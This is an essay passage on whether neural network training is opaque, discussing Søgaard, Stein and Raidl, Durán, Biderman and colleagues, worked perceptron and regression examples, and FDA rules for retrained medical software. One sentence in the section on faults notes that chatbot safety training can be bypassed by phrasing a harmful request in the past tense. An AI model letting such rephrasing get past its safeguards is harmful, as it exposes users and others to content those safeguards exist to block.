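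- Functional transparency is knowledge of which algorithm the program carries out.
- Structural transparency is knowledge of how the code carries it out.
- Run transparency is knowledge of what happened when the program ran on particular hardware and data.

The table applies them to a typical neural network.

| | Training procedure | Finished network |
|---|---|---|
| Functional | Known: gradient descent on a chosen loss | Mostly unknown |
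| Structural | Readable in the training code | Code readable, but the role of most weights unknown |
| Run | Known only from a training record | Anyone with the weights can log every calculation |

Duede and Davey's claim about training covers only functional and structural transparency. Creel shows why a description of the algorithm is not enough for finding errors, since it would not reveal faults in the code or the stored data. For example, cosmologists discovered coding errors in standard software only when they compared two packages that were supposed to calculate the same thing. On telescopes carried by balloons, cosmic rays can flip bits in the stored data.

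Creel counts Lipton's algorithmic transparency as a kind of functional transparency. But training can be transparent in all three of Creel's senses and still opaque in Lipton's, because knowing the algorithm, the code and the log of one run is not enough to prove that a second run would reach the same solution.

### How a network learns and what it has learned

In 2022, the philosopher of science Boge distinguished how a network changes in response to data from what it learns from the data. One of Boge's examples is a study by Baldi and colleagues, who trained deep networks to find signs of new particles in simulated collisions. The networks did well with only basic measurements, such as the momentum of each particle. They improved only modestly when they also received quantities physicists had calculated from those measurements, such as the mass of a particle that had already decayed. Other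 methods depended much more on these quantities, so the deep networks had probably learned something equivalent to them.

The physicists could have a log of every weight update and still not know which quantities the network had found. They might also identify those quantities without knowing anything about the training. Boge thinks that not knowing how a network learned is much like the ordinary complexity of computer simulations, which scientists often put up with. The new and more serious obstacle to scientific understanding, in Boge's view, is not knowing what the network learned.

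This priority makes sense for a physicist, who studies particles. But someone who studies the network itself cannot always separate the two questions. For example, the training history of image classifiers showed that their class-selective neurons were left over from an earlier stage, though they had looked like part of what the networks had learned to use.

### Does the order of the data make training opaque?

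Anders Søgaard asked in 2023 which property of neural networks makes their training opaque. He calls a network training-opaque if experts who inspect it cannot say how the training data led to its parameters. He tests a property by adding it to a model that everyone considers transparent and seeing whether the model becomes opaque.

Søgaard concludes that neural network training is opaque because learning is incremental. The model updates on small batches, the order of the batches affects the result, and nothing guarantees that training converges. He rules out size, continuous values, nonlinear units and hidden units with no obvious meaning as the source. Size alone does not make training opaque because each number in a large model can still be easy to explain. A naive Bayes spam filter, for example, stores the share of spam messages and of other messages that contain each word. Nobody can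 take in a filter with a million words at once, but if its spam share for "prize" is 0.08, then 8 per cent of the spam messages in the training data contained that word.

One of his examples is the perceptron, a simple network from 1958 that changes its weights only when it makes a mistake. It adds the inputs to the weights if the correct answer was yes, and subtracts them if the correct answer was no. Suppose a lender measures income and savings relative to the average, and approves a loan if their weighted sum is above zero. Two past borrowers with inputs (3, 1) and (1, 3) repaid their loans, and one with (−1, −1) did not. Both weights start at zero.

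If the borrower with (3, 1) comes first, the weights become (3, 1). These classify the other two borrowers correctly, so they never change again. If the borrower with (1, 3) comes first, the weights become (1, 3), which also classify everyone correctly. Suppose someone then applies with an above-average income and low savings, (1, −2). The lender approves the loan with the weights (3, 1), which give 3 − 2 = 1, but refuses it with the weights (1, 3), which give 1 − 6 = −5.

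The example supports Søgaard, but his condition about convergence should instead be about whether the solution is unique. The perceptron is guaranteed to converge after a limited number of corrections if some boundary through zero separates the classes. In this case the limit is five, and both runs converged after one. The guarantee doesn't determine which solution the perceptron converges to.

Another of his examples, ID5R, fits this reading. This 1989 method builds a decision tree one training example at a time but rearranges it along the way, so every order leads to the same tree. The house-price model can also learn incrementally without depending on the order. A program can keep running totals of area times price and of area squared, and divide the first by the second after each sale. The three sales give 1,050/3.5 = 300 in any order. Stochastic gradient descent with one step per sale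 ended at 348 when the houses came from smallest to largest, and would end at 332 in the reverse order.

Søgaard claims that even a network with two parameters is training-opaque, because millions of examples may have affected each parameter and developers often don't keep the order in which the examples came. Recording the order solves the second problem, and anyone can then follow the training of the lender's perceptron with pencil and paper. The number of examples is also manageable for the two-weight network that outputs abx. A training run of any length can be drawn as a single curve on a sheet of graph paper, and a little algebra explains where the curve ends.

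A network with 7 billion parameters would remain hard to follow even with a perfect record. Size therefore does matter for training, at least when the parameters affect one another's updates, as they do in a neural network but not in naive Bayes. Order is also not the only source of variation. The two-weight network can train on all its data at every step, which leaves no order to record, and still end at (1, 1) or (−1, −1) depending on its starting weights. (Søgaard argues only that sensitivity to order is enough to cause opacity, so he can accept this.)

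### How much is there to explain?

Training a network with n parameters on m batches involves m × n updates, because each batch changes each parameter only once. Søgaard estimates that an explanation of training has to summarise at least m × n² interactions, and he describes this larger figure as the number of updates. For the first stage of OLMo 3 7B, which took 1.41 million steps, m × n is about 10¹⁶ and m × n² is about 7 × 10²⁵.

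The larger figure, m × n², counts the influences of each parameter's value on the update of every parameter. In the two-weight network, the updates of a and b each depend on both a and b, so each step has two updates and four influences. Storing a run step by step takes m × n numbers, while explaining why each update had the size it did may involve all m × n² influences. Researchers who only want to replay the run don't need to store either set of numbers.

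A good explanation of training would leave out most of the details. Physicists explain the pressure of a gas without listing the collisions of its molecules. Søgaard similarly suggests predicting the finished network, or only its performance, from a few dozen characteristics of the dataset. Scaling laws already predict the loss from even fewer numbers.

### Would a complete record be enough?

Stein and Raidl argue that a record would not remove the opacity. Developers with the code, data and settings already have an exact description of how the weights change, but they often cannot anticipate even roughly what a new setting will do. Stein and Raidl compare training with complex systems in nature, and illustrate sensitivity to the starting point with a simple model of population growth:

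x(t+1) = 4x(t)(1 − x(t))

A population that starts at 0.51 is at 0.530 after ten steps, while one that starts at 0.52 is at 0.996. A biologist cannot measure a real population precisely enough to make long forecasts with such a model. Developers don't have this problem because the computer stores the exact starting weights. Their difficulty is the lack of a shortcut. For this population model, a formula gives x after any number of steps directly:

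x(t) = sin²(2ᵗ arcsin √x(0))

Nobody has a formula that predicts where a training run will end for a realistic network, so finding out usually requires carrying out the run.

Stein and Raidl suspect that some of this opacity is irreducible, but part of their evidence suggests otherwise. They cite He and colleagues, who in 2015 trained the same network from two sets of random starting weights that differed only in their spread. One run converged and the other did not. A short calculation can explain the failure without training the network. On average, each layer of ReLU units halves the squared size of the signal. With the smaller spread, the weights don't compensate for this, so over 30 layers the squared size shrinks about a billionfold. Doubling the variance of the starting weights cancels the effect.

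People who consider the training of neural networks opaque cite an experiment in which Koh and Liang altered one training image so slightly that people could not see the change. After retraining, the network's predictions flipped for 16 of 30 test images. No developer could have foreseen this by looking at the image. But Koh and Liang had searched for a harmful alteration, and other models can also depend strongly on their training data. Moving one of three points can double the slope of a fitted line, even though the data determine that line uniquely.

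Theorists have taken calculations like the one for ReLU units much further. The forum post *Deep neural networks are not opaque* summarises a textbook by Roberts, Yaida and Hanin that studies the whole range of networks that random starting weights can produce. Developers can use the theory to set the learning rate for each layer, for example, and it predicts chaotic behaviour in networks that are deeper than they are wide.

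A commenter on the post objected that people worried about opaque networks want to know what a particular network has learned, whereas the theory addresses how networks learn. For example, if a language model states that Geneva is the capital of Switzerland, a theory of typical networks does not show whether this model has learned a false fact or is giving a wrong answer despite having learned the right one. The author largely conceded the point.

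Another post, *thoughts on learning mechanics*, argues that "the central challenge is not opacity, but complexity", because researchers already know the fundamental laws of deep learning and can measure every weight. Stein and Raidl also trace the difficulty to complexity, so the two positions on opacity differ mainly in wording. They disagree in substance about whether theory can overcome that complexity.

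*The Opacity of Descent* (2026) takes the most pessimistic view. It argues that researchers design a network's structure and loss using ideas they can explain, but cannot predict what kind of minimum stochastic gradient descent will find. They have to wait until after training to understand which features the network has learned. According to the paper, this is a structural limit rather than a temporary gap in knowledge.

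This is often right as a description of current practice. Nobody could have deduced from the rule for gradient descent that a small transformer would learn to add by combining rotations. But the claim of a structural limit is much harder to support, because surprises sometimes become predictable. The edge of stability puzzled researchers in 2021, and three years later Cohen and colleagues could follow a network's long-term path through it with a smooth equation. Language models learn the frequencies of single words before those of longer sequences, and researchers can now expect the same order in a new model.

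The paper's own remedy also depends on what developers can know about the character of the solution before training begins. The paper recommends choosing the scale of the starting weights and learning rates with feature learning in mind. In very wide networks, this choice determines whether training substantially changes the network's internal features or leaves them almost unchanged.

A complete record would therefore show what happened in a training run, but not why that setup led to that kind of network. Researchers have used theory to explain why in some cases, and nobody has shown that the other cases can't be explained this way.

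### Can people trust a model without understanding its training?

Most people affected by a model have concerns other than how it was trained. A patient wants to know why a program flagged a scan and whether it is right, and can't learn either directly from the history of the program's weights. Developers may not need the history either. Biderman and colleagues describe a common view that large experiments, benchmarks and fixes after training are enough as long as the systems keep improving, and they acknowledge that this approach has been undeniably successful.

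Lipton pointed out that humans are not transparent in any of his three senses. Søgaard gives the example of a doctor whose patients with sleep apnoea all happened to have bushy eyebrows. The doctor may associate the two without noticing, and may later forget the patients. No hospital could reconstruct how the association formed, whereas developers could in principle record everything a network saw. Søgaard concludes that networks are less opaque than people in practice. This weakens the demand that networks meet a standard no doctor meets, but the stakes differ because doctors learn from different patients and make different mistakes, while thousands of hospitals may use copies of the same network, with the same flaw.

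Durán (2026), in *Beyond Transparency*, gives a fuller defence of trust without transparency. He argues for computational reliabilism, the view that people are justified in believing a program's output if it comes from a reliable system, meaning one that tends to give true outputs over an appropriate range of cases. Evidence of reliability can come from technical performance, from sound scientific concepts and expertise, and from the scrutiny of other researchers. None of this evidence requires tracing how the program arrived at a particular output.

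Durán does not accept high accuracy alone as evidence. In 2016, Wu and Zhang trained a network on more than 1,850 identity photographs to separate people wanted for or convicted of crimes from people with no convictions. The network scored 0.954 on a scale where guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. When Wu and Zhang assigned the labels at random, its accuracy fell to 48 per cent, so it had apparently picked up a real difference between the two sets of photographs. But a conviction depends on laws, police and courts, and neither a score nor a list of the facial features the network used can justify calling a stranger a criminal because of their face.

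Durán argues convincingly that trust does not require a proof of convergence. The history of training is still relevant, because his indicators of reliability include how developers collected and curated the data, chose the network's structure and settings, and dealt with errors. An outsider who wants to apply his standard therefore needs much of the training record.

Reliability is also a property of a particular system. When developers retrain a model, the old version's successes are evidence of the new version's reliability only if the training procedure dependably produces good models. Judging that requires knowing how much the results of training vary.

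### Faults that tests miss

This problem is most serious for systems that retrain themselves. Suppose a bank retrains its fraud detector every night and releases the new version if it passes a test on 1,000 transactions. If an update introduces a fault that affects one transaction in 1,000, the test has a 37 per cent chance of containing no affected transaction. Even if only 1 per cent of updates had a fault that the test missed, and the faults occurred independently, the bank would have a 97 per cent chance of releasing at least one faulty version within a year.

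If the detector is a logistic regression with a fixed ridge penalty, the bank can at least rule out chance as a cause in advance, because every run that converges on the same data reaches the same solution. With a neural network, the bank has to rely on larger tests and on comparing each version with the previous one.

Biderman and colleagues argue more broadly for preventing faults during training. They compare AI developers to film crews who leave their mistakes for post-production. When OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 2 drew mostly white men for prompts like "CEO", the company secretly added words such as "Black" or "female" to users' prompts. The pictures became more varied, but the bias in the model remained. After Google Photos labelled Black people as apes, Google eventually stopped the software from recognising primates. Safety training for chatbots can be similarly shallow. Further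 training on harmless data can weaken it, and users can sometimes get around it by putting a harmful request in the past tense.

Biderman and colleagues respond to the engineering view by arguing that trial and error can improve the system at hand, but developers can't learn from it when the improvement will stop working. The examples show that repairs often leave the cause in place, but not that a better understanding of training would have prevented these faults. Biderman and colleagues themselves know of no training method that gives an image generator exactly the proportions its developers want.

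Their comparison with aviation also supports both sides. The Wright brothers built a working aeroplane by carefully measuring lift and drag in a wind tunnel, before anyone had a full theory of flight. But engineers needed theory to make flight a predictable branch of engineering.

Some researchers would leave the problem to AI systems that propose hypotheses and run experiments themselves. Biderman and colleagues object that if people cannot follow this research, developers will get better models faster but will still understand the models' failures poorly. This is a fair objection to automated research that aims only at performance. But AI systems could also search for theories of training that people can check, which might make training less opaque.

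### Medical software that changes after approval

Regulators of medical software have to decide how much they need to know about training. When a manufacturer retrains an approved program, patients in effect get a new model. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) allows manufacturers to describe planned changes in a "predetermined change control plan" in their first application. If the agency authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without submitting a new application for each one. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2024) notes that this may be particularly useful for devices designed to evolve.

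The current version of the guidance is the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025). According to Vecchione, in *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*, a plan should describe the intended changes, explain how the manufacturer will develop, validate and introduce them, and assess their impact. Brown and Szewczyk (2025) explain in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* that the guidance also covers labelling and quality control, and sets out when a change still requires a new application.

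Suppose a program detects an eye disease in retinal images, and the manufacturer's plan allows retraining on images from new cameras as long as the program still finds 90 per cent of cases. In a test on 200 patients with the disease, the approved version finds 180, and so does the retrained one. The new version passes, but it may miss up to 20 patients whom the old version found. The manufacturer can check by comparing the two versions' results for each patient. If many results have changed, it can retrain with several random seeds to see whether the new images or chance caused the difference.

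This approach is close to Durán's. The manufacturer commits to a procedure in advance and tests the resulting model, without having to prove which model the training will produce. This is reasonable when updates are occasional and thoroughly tested, especially if the plan requires comparisons between versions as well as a minimum score. Other countries may follow, since the International Medical Device Regulators Forum has finalised principles for agencies that want to adopt such plans (RAPS, *IMDRF details key principles for regulators to adopt PCCPs*).

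Generative AI is harder to regulate in this way. A program that classifies retinal images has a few possible outputs, but one that writes advice to patients can produce countless answers, and a fixed test covers only a tiny share of them. The FDA (2026) asked in an August discussion paper how it should assess such devices before approval and monitor them afterwards. It received more than 500 comments with conflicting advice, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. If a manufacturer retrains such a device, good answers to the old test questions are weak evidence of how it will answer new ones, so regulators have to rely more on monitoring after release.
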